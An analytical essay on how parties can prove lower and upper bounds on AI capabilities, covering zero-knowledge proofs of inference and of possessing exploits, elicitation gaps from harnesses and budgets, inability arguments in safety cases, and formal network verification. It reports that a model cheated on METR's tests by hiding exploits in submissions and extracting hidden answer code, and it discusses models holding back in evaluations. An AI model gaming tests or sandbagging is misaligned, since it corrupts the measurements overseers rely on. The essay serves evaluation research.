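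The 99% means that the procedure gives a false bound with probability at most 1%. It is not the probability that this network is as good as the bound implies, so a counterpart with strong reasons to think the network weak can still doubt it. Hoeffding's inequality is also somewhat cautious, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a bound of about 77%. The margin t shrinks slowly with n, from 15.2 percentage points for 100 tasks to 1.5 for 10,000, and the owner has to prove every run.

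Drawing the tasks late prevents the owner from choosing them and justifies generalising from the sample to the distribution D. It prevents memorisation only if D is large enough. If D is a published pool of 5,000 problems, a network that has memorised the whole pool has a high success rate over D, so the bound is true but of little use.

People can also write new tasks. Eleven mathematicians did this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had not been published. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI thought at least six of its model's attempts were probably right, but other mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of the six. Ten tasks are too few for a useful bound. Even if all six attempts were right and the problems were a random draw, t would be 0.48 and the lower bound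 12%. Expert review also cannot serve as J in a zero-knowledge proof, because J must be a judge that a computer can run.

### Favourable harnesses and repeated attempts

The owner will want to run the test with the best harness available, meaning the best prompt, tools and budget, and a lower bound stays valid when they do. Let θ(W, H) be the success rate of the weights W in harness H. The best the weights can do is the maximum of θ(W, H) over all harnesses, which is at least as large as the rate in any one harness. So if the network solves 75.2% of the tasks in some harness, its best is at least 75.2%. A better harness raises this bound, whereas an upper bound would have to cover harnesses that nobody has tried.

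The harness must not do the work itself. If it passes hard tasks to a stronger model or a person, the bound applies to that combination. The owner also has to fix the harness before the draw, because if they try 100 harnesses on the same 1,000 tasks and report the best one, its score may be high by luck.

Each attempt has up to a 1% chance of giving a false bound, so over 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one false bound can reach 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A counterpart who knows about all 100 attempts can correct for this by allowing each a 0.01% chance of error. Then t rises to 0.068, and 800 successes out of 1,000 support a bound of only 73.2%. A counterpart who doesn't know the number of attempts can't make this correction. If the two parties draw the seed together, the counterpart can count the draws itself. Private rehearsals don't matter because they don't affect a fresh draw.

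Repeated attempts within a single task can also inflate a result. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a network that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. If it guesses 20 times and the owner counts a success whenever any guess matches the answer key, the owner will report success on about 99.7% of the questions. The owner needs the key to pick out the correct guess, and the network would have no key in a real conflict. If the agent can test its own attempts, for example by running 20 candidate exploits on its own copy of a program and submitting the one that works, the ability is real, and the public budget should allow for 20 tries.

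### When only the output is public

Much of the evidence about the strongest models comes without committed weights or proofs of inference. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release included 722 manuscripts, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that they contain claimed solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed. For 127 of those 372, the release also included code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

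A Lean proof lets anyone check the output without trusting OpenAI. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the three manuscripts withdrawn soon after the release had no Lean proofs. But people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, did not match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, though a different one. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official description of the problem expressly excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI's model proved in a later result on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Defining J for an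 exploit raises the same difficulty.

A Lean file also doesn't show whether a model or a mathematician wrote it. To show that particular weights produced it unaided, OpenAI would need a proof of inference that links the text to the weights, and it would have to publish the prompt, since a prompt can contain the solution. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model and replicate the results.

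Even a proof of inference with a public prompt would not show what went into the weights during training. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A proof that begins with finished weights cannot settle the dispute, because the dispute is about how the solution came about.

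The number of failures matters too. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. The October release did include the total number of problems attempted, which puts the success rate at about 9%. But OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what sort of problem it is good at.

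How much a result's origin matters to a counterpart depends on what the counterpart fears. If A holds an exploit that works against B's systems, B is in the same danger whether a model or a person wrote it. But to judge whether A can produce fifty more by next week, B needs to know how much of the work the model did, because A can run more copies of a model far more easily than it can hire more experts.

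### Proving possession of a secret result

OpenAI at first published neither the 1,147-page proof of its particle physics result nor the Lean code, and asked a committee of five physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, two weeks after the announcement, and released the code. Until then outsiders had to rely on the company's word. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle have let them verify that OpenAI had a proof without seeing it, since "I know a Lean proof of this statement" is an existential claim with a certificate that a computer can check.

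Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, did the same sort of thing for software flaws. An analyst who finds a flaw has a choice between publishing it, which endangers users, and telling only the vendor, who may ignore it. Their system lets the analyst prove that the flaw exists and keep the exploit secret. In South and colleagues' method the input is public and the program's weights are secret, but here the program is public and the input is secret:

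*I know an input m such that program P, started on m, commits an error of type E within T steps.*

E might be a buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. The system translates P from C, C++ or Rust into instructions for a simple imaginary processor. One flag records whether the claimed execution broke any of the processor's rules, and another records whether an error of type E occurred. The proof shows that, at the end, the flags record a valid execution and an error. Cuéllar and colleagues produced such proofs for buffer overflows in earlier versions of GRIT and FFmpeg, two graphics libraries, and for Heartbleed, a well-known flaw that made the encryption library OpenSSL leak private data.

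Ordinary security tools look for programs that may leak secrets, and they raise false alarms. For example, many would flag a function that computes its result from a secret, even if it returns "true" whatever the secret is and so reveals nothing. A false alarm in a proof that a leak exists would make the theorem false, so Cuéllar and colleagues count a leak only when the execution certainly contains one, and accept that they may miss some.

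The proof shows that P has a flaw of type E in an emulated environment and that the prover knows how to trigger it, but not that the attack would get past the other defences on B's live system or that the prover could find another flaw. B also learns from the statement which program to inspect and what kind of flaw to look for, so it may be able to fix the program before the talks end.

A party could combine the two methods to prove that its model can find flaws, not just that the party knows of one. The statement to prove would be that weights with fingerprint h, given the source code of P and a jointly drawn seed, write an input that triggers an error of type E. Both the weights and the exploit would stay secret. South and colleagues warn that proving that code a model has written works is much harder if the code is hidden than if it is published, because the proof has to cover every token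 in the right order and then the running of the code.

### From a score to the chance of winning

A proof that A's network finds at least 75.2% of planted flaws does not by itself give a bound on p, A's chance of winning a fight with B. B's systems may be much larger than the test programs, and A may not have access to their source code. The outcome also depends on A's computing power, money, staff and allies, which are not in the weights.

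A's chance of winning, p, depends on B's strength as well as its own. Economists often model a contest by setting p = a/(a + b), where a is A's strength and b is B's. If A proves that a is at least 3, then p is at least 0.75 when b = 1, 0.5 when b = 3 and 0.25 when b = 9. B knows b and can work out the bound, but A does not, so A can prove its minimum strength and still be too optimistic about its chances.

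A lower bound can still prevent a fight even if it doesn't determine p exactly. In the earlier example of mismatched estimates, A would not take less than 0.5, and B, who put A's chance of winning at 0.2, would not give more than 0.4. If A's proof raised B's estimate to 0.3, B would offer as much as 0.5 and they could settle. Whether 800 planted flaws out of 1,000 would raise B's estimate that much depends on how closely B thinks the planted flaws resemble flaws in its own systems.

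## Why failed attempts do not prove that a model cannot do something

A's proof that its network finds at least 75.2% of planted flaws gives B a lower bound on A's ability, but B may care more about an upper bound. Before B opens some of its files to A's agent, B would like to know that the agent cannot break into the rest of B's systems. If the agent can't, A would like to prove it. A could run the agent against a copy of B's systems 1,000 times and prove that every attempt failed. But that proof covers only those 1,000 runs, and B is worried about all the other runs that A might make.

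### What "cannot" means

Let θ(W, H, b, x) be the chance that the weights W do a task T when they run in harness H with budget b on prompt x. The budget may be a number of tokens, an amount of time or a sum of money. A capability upper bound is a claim of this form:

θ(W, H, b, x) < ε for every prompt x, harness H and budget b in a stated range.

The level ε must be above zero, because random sampling can produce any text. "The model cannot do T" is true or false only once ε and the range are fixed, and the same weights can satisfy the claim for one range and violate it for another.

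| Range | What decides whether the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one harness | The weights |
| All prompts up to a stated length, one harness | The weights |
| All harnesses up to a stated size and cost | The weights, and whatever code, tools and other models a harness may contain |
| All further training up to a stated cost | The weights as a starting point, and the available data, training methods and computing power |

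Let T be writing an exploit for a program that the parties draw at random after fixing the prompt, so that the prompt can't be written to contain the exploit. For a single prompt, a tester can estimate θ by running the network on enough draws. For all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, whether the claim holds still depends only on the weights, but checking claims of this type is coNP-complete in general. Sampling does not avoid this difficulty. With about 1.1 million random programs, there is a 95% chance that every prompt with a success rate of 1% or more succeeds on at least one of them, but the tester would have to run about 10^4699 prompts on those programs.

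If the range includes every harness of up to one megabyte, it includes programs that look for flaws without a network, for example by feeding random inputs to the target until it crashes. If one of them produces working exploits for 5% of its targets, the claim with ε = 1% is false for every network, even one whose weights are all zero. A more sensible version would claim that the network adds less than 1% to the success rate of any harness in the range. But if a harness may call outside services, that claim can become false when someone else improves one of those services.

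Further training replaces W with different weights. If some weights for that architecture can do T, someone with a large enough budget can ignore W and train a network to do T from scratch, so the claim that W cannot be trained to do T fails whatever W is. With a small budget, the result depends heavily on both W and whether anyone has good training data for T.

If a claim holds for a wide range of conditions, it holds for any narrower range within it, but the reverse is not true. A tester who has tried one prompt has evidence about that prompt, but a counterpart who fears that A will retrain the network overnight needs a claim about further training.

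Some tasks are impossible for a system however much it computes, because it lacks the necessary information. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, gives the example of a system that sees the first of two random bits and must say whether the two are equal. It will be right half the time. Similarly, a buyer's agent that has seen nothing related to the seller's cost can only guess it. This limit disappears if the buyer gives the agent a tool that can read the seller's files, so it came from the agent's access and had little to do with its weights.

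### What a run of failures does establish

Suppose an agent fails all n tasks drawn independently from a distribution D. If its true success rate on D is q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 failures, the bound is about 0.3%, which means that an agent with a higher success rate would fail all 1,000 tasks less than 5% of the time.

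This evidence is enough for some purposes, but it is less reassuring if the agent can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.3%, the probability of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%. To bring that probability down to 5%, the tester needs an upper bound of about 0.005% on the success rate, which takes about 58,000 failures.

The bound also applies only to D, with the harness, budget and judge that the tester used. It remains correct even if an input that D never produces would succeed every time. Anthropic argues in a paper of 13 November 2026 that tests with single prompts may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A test made up of single messages never samples the later turns of a long negotiation.

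Liu proves that if no individual task has a positive probability of coming up, as when tasks vary continuously, no finite number of exact tests reduces the worst-case error in reconstructing a system's behavior across the distribution. The result assumes that behavior on one task implies nothing about behavior on another, which is too pessimistic for trained networks. It is consistent with the 3/n rule, which bounds an average and does not determine which particular tasks the system can do.

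Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behavior that no efficient examiner can find, even with access to its weights.

### How much elicitation adds

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the best score the same weights can reach within the stated range of prompts, harnesses and budgets. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody knows the best score. But if a model gets different scores in two set-ups within that range, the gap for the lower-scoring set-up is at least the difference between the two scores.

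Models sometimes fail because of the form of the input. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a philosophy paper on whether language models have minds, attributes this to how text is split into tokens. The model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct view of the letters. The paper distinguishes competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behavior on a given occasion, and argues that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability that other evidence supports.

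*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case closer to B's worry. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. After researchers built a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites evidence that on some agentic tasks elicitation makes a much larger difference than the choice of model version.

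That model is old, but newer ones show gaps too. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, which people can solve. It scores players on how few moves they need compared with people. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages as the record grew. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages, it scored 38.3%.

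ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness retains the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, and Astra's best score with it was 99.9%. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0% respectively. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

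ARC Prize publishes both scores because it wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions and also to see what each model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The Standard score may well be fairer for comparing models, but only the higher score matters for an upper bound. The model was the same in both cases, so anyone who had taken 17.5% as the most Astra could score would have been wrong by about 80 points because of how the harness handled memory.

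That may be an extreme case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much larger token budgets raise scores on several benchmarks with one simple harness. Six models got between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, summarised old context when it grew too long, and could submit up to 999 answers. The table compares the models' average scores at the usual published budget and at the larger one.

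| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

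The two large gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains do not prove that the models had reached their limits either. On HealthBench, scores barely rose with more tokens, but the share of tasks that models solved by the study's pass mark rose by 14.2 percentage points when they could submit more than one answer. A score that barely responds to more tokens can therefore still respond to more attempts. In cybersecurity, most of the curves were still rising. The study reused earlier results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden string, and all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, both from Anthropic, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 apparently did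 so because the task was too hard for it, while Mythos Preview did so at a high but not perfect score.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a fixed small budget can therefore understate each new generation by more than the last. The researchers count a task as solved if any submission was correct, even where the model got no feedback and may not have known which answer was right. This rule inflates a lower bound on capability, but it is the careful choice for an upper bound because B cares whether any of A's attempts would work.

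Changing the harness can matter as much as raising the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. It used three harnesses: a plain loop of reasoning and action, one that writes a plan before acting, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 points between harnesses, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect, or by 14 points if those runs count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points.

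Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. But among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from the structured harnesses on the harder tasks. Part of the effect may come from the tools, which differed somewhat between the plain loop and the other two harnesses, and this is one researcher's study of one benchmark. Still, the results give evaluators no reason to expect the gap between harnesses to close as models improve.

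The measured differences in these studies range from 0.3 to 95 points. The largest is GPT-4 Turbo's gain from a new harness and several attempts. An evaluator who wants a safety margin therefore has no standard amount to add to a score and has to justify one for each task.

### Two disputed limits

An upper bound also depends on the judge J. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that harness. In one task, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

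METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives an estimate of more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. All three figures come from the same data, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

Which rule is right depends on what the counterpart cares about. For someone who wants to hire the agent for software work, extracting the answer is a failure. But B fears a break-in, and a model that got hold of files it was not supposed to see has done something close to that. Under the rule used for the 11.3-hour figure, those runs count as evidence of weakness.

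METR still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for classifying dangerous abilities. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning is sensible, but it would miss a model that departed from the trend in a way those benchmarks did not detect. METR also notes that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, but says it did not change any after OpenAI's review.

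The other case concerns cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. A model is Critical in this area if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The announcement meant that OpenAI lacked the evidence to set an upper bound on Astra's abilities, not that anyone had seen Astra do these things.

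On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access", based on its successes in testing. Astra scored 100% on a public exploit benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine.

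OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "can" in 25 days, after a few working exploits. A similar number of failed attempts could not have justified "cannot", because the threshold covers so many possible targets and methods. OpenAI was still developing Astra during those weeks, so the two verdicts may describe different weights. Outsiders could have checked this if OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the weights with each verdict.

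### Inability arguments

AI companies nevertheless have to decide whether to release models, and they often rely on the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. The reasoning appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. To cause the harm in question, someone would need the model to do T.
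2. A model that could do T would also do well on the test tasks.
3. The testers drew out the model's abilities at least as well as anyone else who will have access to it.
4. The model did not hold back in the tests.
5. The model did badly on the test tasks.

The conclusion is that nobody who gets access can cause the harm by using the model.

The poor test result is a measurement, but the other premises are judgments, and each can be wrong independently of the others. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers may find a route to the harm that no tester considered, and the test tasks may be narrower than the real ones. The results on budgets and harnesses cast doubt on the claim that testers have drawn out every ability that others could. A model may also perform below its ability in tests.

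Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) contains a current example. Anthropic treats the model as having abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It reasons that the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. This argument is better than a low score alone because it gives a reason why the failures matter for T. On cyberattacks, Anthropic sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities, which describes the evidence but does not establish a limit on what the model can do.

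Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases part of its case on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

The best defence of such arguments is that few decisions require a claim about every harness. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what particular people could get it to do with limited time and money. If testers with more skill, more computing power and better access have tried hard and failed, those people will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart, who are skeptical of relying on evaluations, accept that this can work in principle for misuse by people. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the chance to train it for the dangerous task.

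They add that this advantage largely disappears if someone steals the weights, and that testers may be less capable than a state with its own specialists. The advantage also does not apply to a model that acts on its own, because such a model may use abilities that no human tester drew out.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on the stakes. Suppose a break-in would cost B 100, and B could prevent it by holding the talks on a separate machine that costs 2. If B cares only about average results, it should skip the machine when it puts the chance of a break-in below 2%. Testing that lowers B's estimate to 1% is then enough, even though it is far from a proof. If a break-in would cost 10,000, B needs an estimate below 0.02%, so the same testing is not enough.

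*Safety Cases* (2024) rates inability arguments, which claim that a system lacks dangerous abilities, as potentially strong if the developer can show a large margin, but weak in scalability. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though even for this model it is hard to rule out what a better harness might add. A system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, so the premise that it does badly on the tests would be false. That premise is already false for Astra on cyberattacks.

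An argument that a model cannot do something also goes out of date. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that by November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Test results for earlier models do not establish an upper limit on what these newer ones can do. Companies hope to get early warning from precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart reply that both might appear at the same time.

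In a negotiation, a party that wants its model to look harmless gains from bad elicitation, and the error hurts its counterpart. A party trying to prove a lower bound hurts only itself if it elicits badly. So when A wants to show that its model cannot do something, B should choose the tasks, the harness and the budget, which A can allow without showing its weights. The two parties draw the random seeds together, and A proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights failed on each of B's n tasks. If B drew the tasks at random from a distribution, the 3/n bound follows for that distribution and harness. The proof does not cover harnesses that B did not think of, or a retrained copy with a different fingerprint. B's choice of tests also shows A which systems B is worried about.

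## Certificates that a network never does something

A's failed tests don't show what its agent would do on inputs that nobody tried. Several methods can give short proofs that some networks never do a particular thing, but unless NP equals coNP, no method can give one for every network that never does it. The methods differ mainly in how much they cover and how large a network they can handle.

### Limits on what each neuron can output

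The most developed methods work out limits on every value the network computes, layer by layer. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a toy network might decide whether a seller accepts an offer, which is described by an input x between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x), and its output is y = h₁ − h₂. The seller accepts if y is above 0.3, and the goal is to prove that this never happens.

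The crudest method computes a range for each number. h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which does not rule out acceptance. The bound is loose because no input produces both h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.

Straight lines give a tighter bound because they vary with x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at least x/2, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2. This bound still exceeds 0.3, and no other choice of lines improves it.

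Splitting the problem into two cases proves that the seller never accepts. If x is at least 0, then y = x − 2x = −x, which is at most 0. If x is below 0, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. The certificate lists the cases and the slopes of the lines for any case that needs them, and a verifier only has to redo the arithmetic.

Some programs combine such bounds with case splits in a search called branch and bound. They split on a neuron whose sign is undecided, try to prove each half, and continue until they prove every case or find a counterexample. With k undecided neurons there can be 2^k cases, so the search may take too long to finish. One of the strongest of these programs is alpha-beta-CROWN, where alpha refers to the slopes and beta to multipliers that carry each case's assumptions into the bounds. It runs on graphics processors and won VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network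 verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2024.

The clearest successes are with small networks that have few inputs. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, and one version of it uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved for most of these networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value for every input in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

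Verifiers have also handled far larger networks, but for narrower claims. VNN-COMP has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The task is to prove that slight changes to the pixels of one photo do not change the classifier's answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that most work on verifying networks concerns local claims like this, about inputs close to a given one.

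A buyer's message need not resemble any other message. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and limits on those numbers wide enough to cover all 50,000 tokens at every position would probably become too loose to prove anything after a few layers. Handling each token separately leads back to checking every possible message.

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that made certified networks violate their certificates, because the certificates assumed exact arithmetic and the networks rounded. A and B therefore need a certificate for the arithmetic that the committed network uses.

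### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that cover every input by first reverse-engineering the algorithm a network's weights had learned, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They trained 151 small transformers from different random starts to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. There are only 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so they could test them all and compare each proof with the network's actual behavior.

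The networks attend more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copy the number they attend to into the answer. A direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

A compact proof has two parts. C is a program that computes a number from the weights. Q is a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. Running C on particular weights then gives a certified bound b:

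average of f(correct answer, network's answer) over all inputs ≥ b

Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average is the accuracy. Since Q holds for all weights, a mistaken idea about how the network works can make the bound lower than it could have been, but not false. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of these versions.

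| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Inputs left uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | about 13,000, all of them real errors |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | about 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | about 5 million |
| Sub-cubic without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% | about 10.9 million |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that if one of these transformers is right on certain simple inputs, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. A simple input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The work is therefore proportional to 64 cubed, about 4 million times less than brute force. The proof counts an input as wrong unless the network gets every related simple input right in the worst order, which lowers the accuracy it can prove by almost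 five points.

The sub-cubic proof bounds parts of the calculation separately and adds up the worst cases, instead of going through all combinations of three numbers. This can combine values that never occur together, the same error as pairing h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0 in the toy network. For example, if f = y and g = −y, where y is 0 or 1, the sum is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −1, which add up to −1. The refinement in the table moves the part of g that depends on y into f before taking the minimums. This doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

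A proof has to assume the worst possible value for anything the interpretation leaves unexplained. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers), and the product is a simple pattern plus small errors. A program can measure those errors by multiplying the matrices out. A faster program simplifies each matrix first, which leaves four sets of errors and no information about how they combine. When Gross and colleagues assumed the worst combination, their limit on the final error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

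A rough calculation shows why errors compound. If 64 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.08, but if they all have the same sign, it is 0.64, eight times as much. If this factor of 8 recurs at each of four successive steps, the worst case is 4,096 times the typical one, and a large language model has many more than four steps.

A better bound on the same remainder can certify many more inputs. One sub-cubic version simplified the direct path and bounded the remainder crudely, which certified the right answer on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A different bound on that remainder raised the share certified to 63.3%.

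The method scales with the number of inputs. For the maximum of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certified 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. But the models were still one-layer transformers on the same task.

Follow-up work has stayed with toy tasks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to a layer of ReLU neurons in networks trained on clock arithmetic. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two teams published explanations of the same kind of network that both looked valid but contradicted each other. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross used the approach to settle the disagreement. They turned a new explanation into a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and certified at least 95% accuracy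 for 45% of their networks. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. *Evaluating Explanations* rates compact proofs as promising by criteria from the philosophy of science, though Jaburi also helped with a proof in the original paper.

### From accuracy to "never"

Gross and colleagues proved only lower bounds on accuracy, but the template works for any exactly defined score. Let f be 1 when the seller's network accepts less than 50 and 0 otherwise. If a proof shows that the average of 1 − f is at least b, then the average of f is at most 1 − b. A proof as tight as the cubic one would show that the network accepts less than 50 on at most 4.69% of inputs.

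If N inputs are equally likely, the share on which the network does the forbidden thing is a multiple of 1/N, so an upper bound below 1/N proves that the network never does it. For 16,777,216 inputs, the bound must be below about 0.000006%. For messages of 1,000 tokens, it must be below about 10^−4699, so a proof of this type that fails to cover even a tiny share of messages cannot rule out a bad one.

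Proving that a network lacks an ability raises a second difficulty. A network that finds the largest of four numbers has a mechanism that a proof can follow. A network that refuses low offers might have one too, if it compares the price with 50 somewhere inside. But a network that can't write exploits may have no mechanism for writing them, and the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Mathematicians believe that the digit 7 makes up a tenth of the digits of π because they see no reason why it shouldn't, but nobody has proved it. The centre, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, funded the work on compact proofs and still concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks.

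### Counting what fits in the weights

Some universal claims follow from a network's size alone. Suppose A's agent works with a 2-gigabyte file of random keys that belongs to B, and B fears that A will train the file into the agent's network and take it away. The network has a billion 8-bit weights, or 8 billion bits, and the file has 16 billion random bits, so the network cannot store the whole file.

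If the harness gives the network a block's number, requires it to return that block, and switches off random choice, each setting of the weights produces exactly one file. There are at most 2^8,000,000,000 settings, but 2^16,000,000,000 possible files. If the file was chosen at random, the chance that some setting reproduces all of it is therefore at most 2^−8,000,000,000.

This argument is stronger than the others in that it covers all possible weights for the architecture, so A can't get around it by retraining. B only needs to know how many weights there are and how many bits each takes. But the network could still hold half the file, and the most important keys might all be in that half.

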